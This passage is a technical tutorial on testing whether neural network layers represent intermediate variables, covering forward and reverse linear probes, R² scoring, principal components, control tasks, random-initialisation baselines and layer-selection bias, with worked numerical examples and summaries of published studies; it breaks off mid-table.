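# Testing whether a neural network layer represents an intermediate variable: probes, reverse probes and quantised reverse probes

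## Intermediate variables, layers and variance explained

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, so a network can solve a problem by a method that nobody wrote down. To find out which method it uses, researchers can choose a quantity that a given method would have to compute along the way, then look for it inside the network with probes, which are small statistical models fitted to the network's internal numbers. A forward probe predicts the quantity from the internal numbers, and a reverse probe does the opposite. As *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, neuroscientists fit models in the same two directions to recordings of neural activity and call them decoding and encoding models, respectively. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) similarly call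 the two probes decoding and encoding probes in *Beyond Decodability*.

### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each layer consists of units that multiply each number they receive by a weight, add up the products and pass the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, also called its hidden state. A layer of 768 units produces a vector of 768 activations per input, so a thousand inputs give a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns. A probe uses such a table, with an extra column for the variable under test.

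Transformers, the design behind current language models, take a sequence of tokens as input. The tokens may be pieces of text, patches of an image or plain numbers, and the network keeps a separate vector for each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, known as the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while the perceptron layers between them work on each position separately.

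A researcher probing a transformer has to pick a position as well as a layer, because a variable may be present at the last position and absent at the first. There is also no reason to expect the variable to be represented by a single unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate the weights that act on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Probes therefore use a weighted combination of all the activations.

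### What counts as an intermediate variable

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, define an intermediate as a quantity that a transformer uses during its computation but that is not a direct input or output. In symbols,

Y = g(X, I),

where X is the input, Y the output, I the intermediate variable and g the method that combines them.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained small transformers to read pairs of numbers (x, y) lying on a line through the origin, then one more x, and give the matching y. The rule is y = wx. The slope w stays the same within a sequence, changes from one sequence to the next, and appears in neither the input nor the output. For example, given the pairs (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.3) and then x = 0.7, the right answer is 0.35, since w is 0.5. The obvious method is to work out w from the pairs and multiply it by the last x, in which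 case I = w and g(X, w) = wx.

But a network can get every answer right without computing w at all. Suppose it has seen one pair, (x₁, y₁), and must find y₂ from x₂. It can calculate

y₂ = (y₁/x₁)·x₂,

where the bracket is w: 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Or it can calculate

y₂ = (x₂/x₁)·y₁,

where the bracket is the ratio of the two x values: 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The second route never produces w. Both give the same output for every possible input, so no amount of testing from outside could separate them. Until someone looks inside, w is only a candidate.

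In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) determined which intermediate variables a network used by examining its internals. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the network could have subtracted one square from the other or multiplied the sum by the difference. Forward probes on the attention layer's output recovered a² and −b² almost perfectly, but did no better than the floor on a + b and a − b. Most of the team's causal tests also indicated that the network used the squares.

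Anyone who has the pairs can work out w, so the input already contains the information about w. Researchers want to know whether some layer computes w, and whether the rest of the network then relies on the result.

### Variance, regression and R²

When the variable is a number, researchers usually score a probe by the share of variance it explains. The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their distances from their respective means. It is positive when the two tend to rise together, negative when one falls as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relation. (Statistical software often divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes no difference to what follows.)

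Linear regression predicts a target variable as a weighted sum of other variables, the predictors, plus a constant, using the weights and constant that minimise the sum of squared errors. With one predictor, the prediction is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor.

Suppose a researcher runs five sequences through a network, records the activation of one unit, and fits a line that predicts the slope w from it. The activations have mean 2 and variance 2, the values of w have mean 3 and variance 2, and the covariance is 1.6. The fitted line is then predicted w = 1.4 + 0.8 × activation.

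| Sequence | Activation | True w | Predicted w | Squared error | Squared distance of w from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 3.60 | 10 |

The score is

R² = 1 − (residual sum of squares)/(total sum of squares) = 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64.

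The denominator is the error from ignoring the activation and guessing the mean, 3, every time. R² is the fraction of this error that the probe removes, so it is 0 if the probe removes none of the error and 1 if it removes all of it. Some papers instead report the remaining fraction, here 0.36, and call it unexplained variance.

Scoring a probe on the same examples used to fit it overstates how well it predicts new examples. A linear probe on a layer with 768 activations has 768 weights, so with only 500 examples it can nearly always match every target exactly, even if the targets are random numbers. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) discusses this problem for biological data with more predictors than observations. The remedy is to fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on a held-out part. Shen and colleagues, for example, fitted their probes on 80% of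 their data and scored them on the remaining 20%.

On held-out data, R² can fall below zero and has no lower limit. A regression with a constant can do no worse than the mean on the data it was fitted to, because setting all the weights to zero would give the mean, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new data. For example, if three new sequences have activations 1, 2 and 3 and true slopes 4, 3 and 2, the line above predicts slopes of 2.2, 3.0 and 3.8. The squared errors sum to 6.48 against a total sum of squares of 2, so R² is 1 − 3.24 = −2.24. Hawinkel and colleagues treat the held-out score as a comparison between the probe and a model that always predicts the average, so a negative value means that the probe predicts worse than that model.

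A reverse probe predicts a whole vector of activations, and the scores for its units can be combined in two ways. The reverse R² used here divides the squared error summed over all units by their summed squared deviations from the mean, then subtracts the result from 1. This gives the share of the layer's total variance that the probe explains. The Python function *r2_score* in scikit-learn offers this as an option, but by default it scores each unit separately and takes the plain average. The two results can differ greatly. If one unit has variance 99 and the probe explains 10% of it, while another has variance 1 and the probe explains 90%, the plain average is 0.5 and the share of total variance is 0.108.

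### Principal components

A layer's total variance is the sum of the variances of its units, but units are often correlated, in which case their separate variances include the same variation more than once. Principal components remove this overlap. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes how to find them. The first component is the direction in activation space along which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. The activations measured along these directions are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the layer's total (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*), so each component accounts for a definite share of that total.

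Suppose that the layer has two units, the one in the table and another whose activations for the same five sequences are 1, 0, 2, 4 and 3. Each unit has variance 2, so the total is 4, and their covariance is 1.6. The first principal component runs along the sum of the two units and has variance 3.6, which is 90% of the total. The second runs along their difference and has the other 10%.

A unit's share of the variance depends on the scale of its activations. If the first unit's activations were ten times larger and the next layer's weights on that unit ten times smaller, the network would compute the same outputs, but that unit would account for 99% of the pair's variance. Principal component analysis assumes, as Shlens states, that the directions with the largest variance are the ones that contain what the investigator is looking for. That assumption is reasonable in Shlens's example of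 cameras filming a ball on a spring, but it may or may not hold in any given neural network.

### Three meanings of "represents"

Saying that a layer represents an intermediate variable w can mean that a simple function can read w out of the activations, that w accounts for much of the activations' variance, or that the network uses the layer's encoding of w to produce its output. A forward probe tests whether w is readable, and a reverse probe measures how much of the variance w explains. Testing whether the network uses the encoding requires changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as it would if w had changed.

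Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by representation. They find an even weaker sense, in which a state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, every layer that preserves the input represents w, along with everything else one could calculate from the input. This is why probes are kept simple. The signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but only after much more processing, and few people would say that the retina recognises objects. Linear readability is a proxy for whether the next stage could use the information directly. Baker and colleagues are explicit that decoding cannot show whether the system actually uses what the decoder finds.

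Their scheme has no level for share of variance, and a variable can be readable from a layer yet explain little of its variance. In the two-unit layer above, a variable equal to the difference between the units would be perfectly readable but would explain only a tenth of the variance. The same happens in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a multilayer perceptron to report an easy fact about a string of zeros and ones, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. It learned to report both without error on new strings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of this sort, the easy fact explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one only about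 5%. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy fact and showed almost no trace of the hard one. A small share of variance is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a variable.

Being able to read a variable from a layer's activations also doesn't imply that the network uses those activations to compute its answer, or vice versa. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts the objects in an image. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the positions that held objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did worse at those positions, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of images,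 but a single clear case is enough to rule out both implications.

Kantamneni and colleagues count a high reverse R² as weak causal evidence, because it would be hard to explain why much of a network's layer would encode a quantity its computation did not require. Shen and colleagues regard reverse probing as only observational, and so unable to establish what role a variable plays in the computation. Their view is safer, since a reverse probe never alters a run and a quantity correlated with w could produce the same score. Lampinen and colleagues do not include variance explained in their definition of a representation. They call a pattern of activity a representation when a decoder can reliably read the expected content from it and changing the pattern alters behaviour in the expected way.

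## Forward probes: predicting a variable from a layer

To fit a forward probe, a researcher needs inputs with known values of the variable. This is easy in the slope task, because the researcher chooses w when generating the sequences. Kantamneni and colleagues drew 5,000 values of w between −0.75 and 0.75 and generated 65 points for each. The researcher runs the inputs through the trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the activations at each layer and position. The researcher then fits a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, using some of the inputs, and scores it on the others. Plotting the scores against depth shows where the variable becomes readable.

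If a researcher pools several positions from each sequence, the training and held-out sets have to be split by sequence. All the rows from one sequence share the same w, so with a random split of the rows, the probe could score well by recognising sequences it was trained on. Where possible, the inputs should also vary other quantities independently of w, because a probe can otherwise predict w from a quantity correlated with it. Conditional probing is one remedy when the two can't be separated.

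### Fitting the probe

Let h be the vector of activations for one input, β a vector with one weight per activation, and c a constant. Linear regression, also known as ordinary least squares, chooses β and c to minimise

Σᵢ (wᵢ − β·hᵢ − c)²,

where i runs over the training inputs. A formula gives the answer directly. If H is the table of activations and w the column of slopes, both with their means subtracted, then

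β = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀw.

The inverse doesn't exist if the layer has more activations than there are training inputs. If some activations are nearly combinations of others, the inverse exists but the weights can become huge and depend mostly on noise. Ridge regression deals with both problems by penalising large weights. It minimises

Σᵢ (wᵢ − β·hᵢ − c)² + α‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The solution becomes β = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹Hᵀw, with I the identity matrix. For the five sequences used earlier to illustrate R², ordinary least squares gives a slope of 8/10 = 0.8 and ridge regression gives 8/(10 + α), so α = 10 halves the slope to 0.4. R² on those five sequences falls from 0.64 to 0.48. With hundreds of activations, though, the penalised weights usually predict new inputs better.

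When the variable is a category, such as a digit or a part of speech, the probe is a linear classifier. It computes a score sₖ = βₖ·h + cₖ for each category k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(sₖ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct category. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41 if the first category is correct and 2.41 if the third is. No formula gives the best weights, but the problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. Researchers usually report the classifier's accuracy.

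### Probing layer by layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that two groups working on language networks independently introduced probes of intermediate layers in 2016 as well.

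Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own target, the class of the image. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 94% after the first of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. It fell at nearly every step and rose only once, by one percentage point. Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a 128-layer network they had built with a connection that bypassed its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

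The error falls because information about the class takes a form that a linear probe can read more easily. The amount of that information can only stay the same or shrink with depth, because a layer can't add information about the image that its input lacked. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. The network's last layer is also a linear classifier, and Alain and Bengio observed that the earlier layers gradually bring the classes closer to a form it can separate. Likewise, if probe accuracy for an intermediate variable rises with depth, the variable is becoming easier to read. Accuracy may fall again once later layers no longer use the variable.

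### Variables stored in another form

A network that uses the slope w need not store w itself. It could store the logarithm of w, or w², and a linear probe for w might then miss it. Kantamneni and colleagues designed the Taylor probe for such cases. It looks for a polynomial in the variable,

f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ,

that is a linear function of the activations. Since most smooth functions on a bounded range are close to some polynomial, the probe covers many possible encodings at once.

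The Taylor probe fits both sides together using canonical correlation analysis, because ordinary least squares would reach a perfect but trivial fit by setting every coefficient to zero. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the powers of w and a weighted sum of the activations that have the highest possible correlation with each other. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so shrinking the coefficients doesn't improve the fit. The probe's R² is the square of this correlation. When n = 1, the only power is w itself, and the probe gives the same R² as ordinary linear regression on the data used for fitting.

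Suppose that w takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often and that a layer has one unit, whose activation is w².

| w | Activation | w × activation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −8 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum | | 0 |

Because w has mean zero, its covariance with the activation is the average of the last column, which is 0. The best line is therefore flat, and the linear probe has an R² of 0. A quadratic Taylor probe has coefficients a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 and an R² of 1. The same happens for any distribution of w that is symmetric about zero, since the contributions of w and −w to the covariance cancel.

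The result depends on the inputs as well as the layer. If w were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the linear probe on the same unit would score 0.94, because w² is close to a straight line over that range. A researcher who tested only positive slopes would conclude that the layer stores w almost linearly. A perfect quadratic score also doesn't mean that w can be recovered. The unit above has the same activation for w = 2 and w = −2, so the network would have to get the sign from somewhere else.

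Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on the slope task, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 units per layer. Most of the larger models encoded w linearly, while many of the smaller ones did not encode it at all. Three showed signs of a quadratic encoding. Probes with polynomials of degree higher than two gave no meaningful improvement. In the best-performing models, the encoding of w and the accuracy of the predictions improved together as the models were given more points.

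The Taylor probe allows for a nonlinear function of the variable but still reads the activations linearly. Suppose a layer has two units, each equal to 1 or −1 at random, and the variable is their product. The units determine the variable, yet every Taylor probe scores 0 because neither unit is correlated with the product. Reading the variable would require a probe that can multiply, such as a small multilayer perceptron. But then it would be hard to tell whether the network or the probe had done the multiplication.

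### Following a calculation through a language model

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* to find out when a language model works out the answer to a sum. Models often do better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model could use these steps to reach its answer, or it could have already found the answer while reading the question and written the steps afterwards.

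The team generated arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The letters, digits and signs varied between problems, and every variable had a single-digit value. After three worked examples in the prompt, the model would copy out both equations, write that B is 5, substitute 5 for B in the first equation and finish with A = 6. The five difficulty levels differed in the number of steps, the order of the equations, and whether the problem included an equation that the answer didn't need. All the problems at a level had the same format, so a given position always played the same role.

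Kudo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier with ten categories, one per digit, for every combination of variable, layer and position. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. The test problems shared no sums with the training problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. They counted a variable as computed at the first position where the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer and position for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights.

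| Problem | Variable | While reading the problem (%) | During the written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B (given) | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 35.8 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 50.5 | 100 |
| | A | 17.9 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 50.6 | 100 |
| | B | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A | 18.1 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | C (not needed) | 43.7 | 23.7 |

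Only a value stated outright in the problem was fully readable before the reasoning began. Every value that took calculation became readable during the reasoning, typically a few tokens before the model wrote it down. The value of the unneeded variable never became readable. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, showed the same pattern on the two-step problem.

The evidence that the final answer was missing at first is strong. For five of the nine models, accuracy for A before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%, as expected if the probes were guessing the most common digit. The evidence on B is less clear. Accuracy for B before the reasoning was 50.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in the 32-billion-weight version, so the 90% threshold misses a good deal of partial information. Some of that information may come from the probe, since a linear probe can itself add two numbers that a layer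 stores separately.

Kudo and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B for the answer without any steps. It got 77.8% of the two-step problems right, and the best probe for A reached 80.7%. Neither variable passed the threshold at any position. However, the model got more than a fifth of the problems wrong, so one wouldn't expect a probe for the right answer to be 90% accurate.

The team then tested which activations the output depended on. They used activation patching, which copies activations saved from a run on one problem into a run on another. Each patch replaced the activations for one whole equation in four neighbouring layers, and it succeeded if the model then gave the answer to the first problem. Patches within the written reasoning often changed the final answer, whereas patches within the problem statement had little effect. For example, when the model was about to write the value of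 B, replacing the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning changed the value. Replacing those for the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, even though probes there had been right about half the time.

This supports the view that the model calculates as it writes. But the team kept the text of the reasoning fixed up to the token being tested, so the model could read "2 + 3" again just before it had to give B. The patching therefore shows that the model relies on the restated sum when it has one, but not whether it had also worked out B earlier.

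### Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

If a probe is powerful enough, it can learn to compute the variable from whatever the layer contains, and a high score then reflects what the probe can compute more than what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. For example, "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence, including the held-out ones. These labels have no pattern, so a probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorising its label.

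| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the perceptron was more accurate than the simpler probe (92.3% against 89.0%), but its selectivity was −0.7.

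Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that probes use it to predict the part of speech.

A numerical variable needs a different control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the inputs, refits the probe, and reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes, 1 − (probe error)/(control error). This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a word keeps its random label in the held-out data, so a probe can succeed by memorising. After a complete shuffle, nothing learned from the training data applies to the held-out data, so even a very powerful probe will fail. If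 the errors are squared and the control probe does no better than predicting the mean, the score is R².

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the variable T and the representation R,

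I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. A probe's cross-entropy on new data can't, on average, be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carried at least 3.38 bits. A worse probe that left 0.5 bits would have given a bound of 3.11 without any change in the vectors. A better probe always gives a tighter bound, and on this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

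They also objected to control tasks because the best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which worked by prompting the language model itself, scored 74.5% on such labels.

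The same paper also contains the best argument against using powerful probes for intermediate variables. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if BERT gives different vectors to different sentences, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT. They conclude that future work should study how easily information can be extracted. Similarly, a perfect probe could work out the slope w from any layer that preserved the input. A restricted probe, preferably one that can't do the calculation itself, is a better test of whether a layer has computed w. A linear probe is a good choice for w because it can't divide y by x, but it is less safe for a sum because it can add. Powerful probes are more useful for negative results, because if even a well-trained perceptron can't recover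 a variable, the layer has probably lost it.

### The random-initialisation baseline

Unlike control tasks, which change only the labels, the random-initialisation baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network with an untrained copy. The copy has the same architecture but the random weights from which training starts. Because it is untrained, any score the probe reaches on it comes from the input, the architecture and the probe.

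A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer. Random layers transform the input in many different ways, and a theorem on random features explains why linear probes do well on the results. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer. Without the untrained baseline, a reader might credit the 96.6% to training.

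Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the baseline into a measure. They asked how well one can reconstruct what goes into a layer of an image network from what comes out, and defined the part due to learning as

R²(trained) − R²(random).

They addressed the dispute over probe capacity by using several probes, from a linear one solved by formula to wide perceptrons. The wider probes often recovered more, but the difference in score between the trained network and an untrained copy had the same sign for the linear probe and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases. The choice of probe therefore affected this comparison much less than it affected the scores themselves.

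A difference near zero doesn't prove that training taught the layer nothing about the variable, because probes on two layers can reach the same score using different information. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained recurrent layer and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words, whereas those on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

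### The bias from reporting the best layer

Researchers who probe every layer tend to report the highest score, which is biased upwards. Every held-out score contains some error from the particular inputs in the test set, and picking the highest score favours layers where that error is positive. If 12 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would exceed the true value by 0.033 on average. In practice, the layers are scored on the same test inputs, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias grows with the number of layers and positions tried and with the noise in each score.

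Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy overstates that accuracy, and published estimates of this bias vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and found that the best layer's accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen without the test data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers networks trained on recordings of brain activity, the bias averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer chosen on the test data appeared to beat the output, but the one chosen on separate validation data did worse than the output. The largest middle-layer advantage that remained when validation data were used also appeared in an untrained copy of the network, so it came from the architecture.

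The bias is unimportant in the arithmetic study, where accuracy jumped from 50% to 100%. With 2,000 test problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so chance would raise the highest accuracy among many layers and positions by only a few points.

The usual remedy is nested cross-validation. The researcher divides the inputs into parts, called folds, and holds one out. They use the other folds to choose the layer, the ridge penalty and any other settings, and the held-out fold only for the final score. They then repeat the process with each of the other folds held out in turn. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a version of this to 444 programming tasks with 50 random splits. Layer 30 was best most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and layer 29 was best in 13. The evidence that a variable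 is readable somewhere in the later layers can therefore be much stronger than the evidence for which layer is best.

### Probing practice in late 2026

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined most of these precautions. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning, one token at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. The probe had to predict from the copied activations alone whether each copy would lead to the right answer. The study covered 25 reasoning tasks and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with a separate linear classifier for each task and layer.

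They split the data into five folds by question, since activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble one another. They rescaled every activation to the same variance so that the penalty on large weights would apply equally to them, and chose the strength of the penalty by nested cross-validation. Most copies failed, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been accurate but useless. They therefore reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. The average was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

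A probe could partly predict whether a copy succeeded from the token's position in the reasoning, because copies from early positions succeeded more often. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. One control shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position, so that position was the only useful clue. Probes trained on it averaged 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result. They probed three late layers and reported the middle one, whose average score was within 0.003 of the best. The result was weakest for Qwen on questions about cause and effect, where the probe scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

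Mehrafarin and Konstas also examined the weights of their probes, which researchers often treat as the direction in which a layer represents a variable. Suppose one unit's activation is the variable plus some noise, and another unit's is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so it gives the second a large weight even though it is unrelated to the variable. In their probes, the weights pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the average activations for successes and failures. The median cosine similarity between the probe weights and the probe's activation pattern, a direction almost identical to that difference, was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction. A forward probe's weights show how to read a variable from a layer, but finding out how the layer's activations change with the variable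 requires predicting the activations from the variable.

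## Reverse probes: predicting a layer from a variable

A reverse probe is a regression that predicts all of a layer's activations from the known values of a variable. It uses the same table as a forward probe, with one row per input. Kantamneni and colleagues used a reverse probe to check that their transformers had not encoded the slope w in some insignificant part of the activations.

### One regression per unit

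Let h be the vector of activations for one input and z the variable, or a column of several variables. The probe predicts

ĥ = Az + b,

where A has one row per unit and one column per variable. Fitting chooses A and b to minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Azᵢ − b‖². The solution, which Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) derive in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, is

A = Cov(h, z) Cov(z)⁺,

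where Cov(h, z) is the table of covariances between each unit and each variable, and b makes the average prediction equal the average activation. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one and still works when a variable is constant or duplicates the others. Kutluozen and colleagues needed it because 12 of the 32 numbers that described each of their test images never changed.

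With a single variable, the coefficient for unit j is

aⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, z)/Var(z),

which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. Each unit's line depends on that unit alone, so fitting all the units together gives the same result as fitting them one at a time. In a forward probe, by contrast, the weight on a unit depends on which other units are in the layer.

In symbols, the reverse R² defined earlier, which pools all the units, is

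R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation vector. On the data used for fitting, and with no penalty on the coefficients, this equals the variance of the predictions, summed over units, divided by the layer's total variance.

We can calculate the reverse R² for the five sequences used earlier to illustrate R². The slopes w were 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The first unit's activations were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second unit's were 1, 0, 2, 4 and 3. The slopes and each unit's activations all have variance 2. The covariance with w is 1.6 for the first unit and 1.4 for the second, and dividing these by the variance of w gives reverse coefficients of 0.8 and 0.7. The predictions have variances of 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 and 0.7² × 2 = 0.98, which sum to 2.26. The layer's total variance is 2 + 2 = 4, so the reverse R² is 2.26 / 4 = 0.565.

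A reverse probe for one variable needs little data. On a layer of 768 units, it fits 768 separate regressions, each with only a slope and a constant, whereas a forward probe fits 768 weights to a single target. Overfitting becomes a concern when z has many columns. Shen and colleagues used ridge regression, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation, to predict the activations of speech and text models from several sets of features at once.

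The ridge penalty matters less in a reverse probe than in a forward probe. In a reverse probe for one variable, ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the variable's squared distances from its mean, so the shrinkage doesn't depend on the layer. A forward probe needs large weights to predict from a layer with small activations, and the penalty shrinks those weights. When Kutluozen and colleagues replaced a fixed penalty with one chosen by cross-validation, the reverse R² for DINOv3, an image network, changed by at most 0.0042. The forward R² for an untrained copy, whose activations had far less variance, rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

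### Powers and categories

The probe is linear in z, but z can contain any function of the variable. Kantamneni and colleagues regressed the activations on w and w² together, so a unit that stored either one, or any weighted sum of the two, would count as fully explained. They did not need the Taylor probe's canonical correlation analysis, because the activations are a fixed target. Together, w and w² often explained a large share of the variance. But their layers were small and their task depended on a single hidden quantity, so a single variable probably won't explain as much of a large language model's layer.

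For a categorical variable, the researcher gives each category an indicator column, which is 1 for inputs in that category and 0 for the rest. This is called one-hot encoding. All inputs in a category then get the same prediction, and the vector with the smallest squared error from a set of vectors is their mean, so the probe predicts the mean activation vector of each category. The total sum of squares splits into two parts,

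Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖² = Σₖ nₖ‖mₖ − h̄‖² + Σₖ Σ_{i in k} ‖hᵢ − mₖ‖²,

where nₖ is the number of inputs in category k and mₖ is their mean. The second part is the probe's error. The reverse R² is therefore the between-category variance divided by the total variance.

| Category | Activations (two units) | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance from overall mean (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
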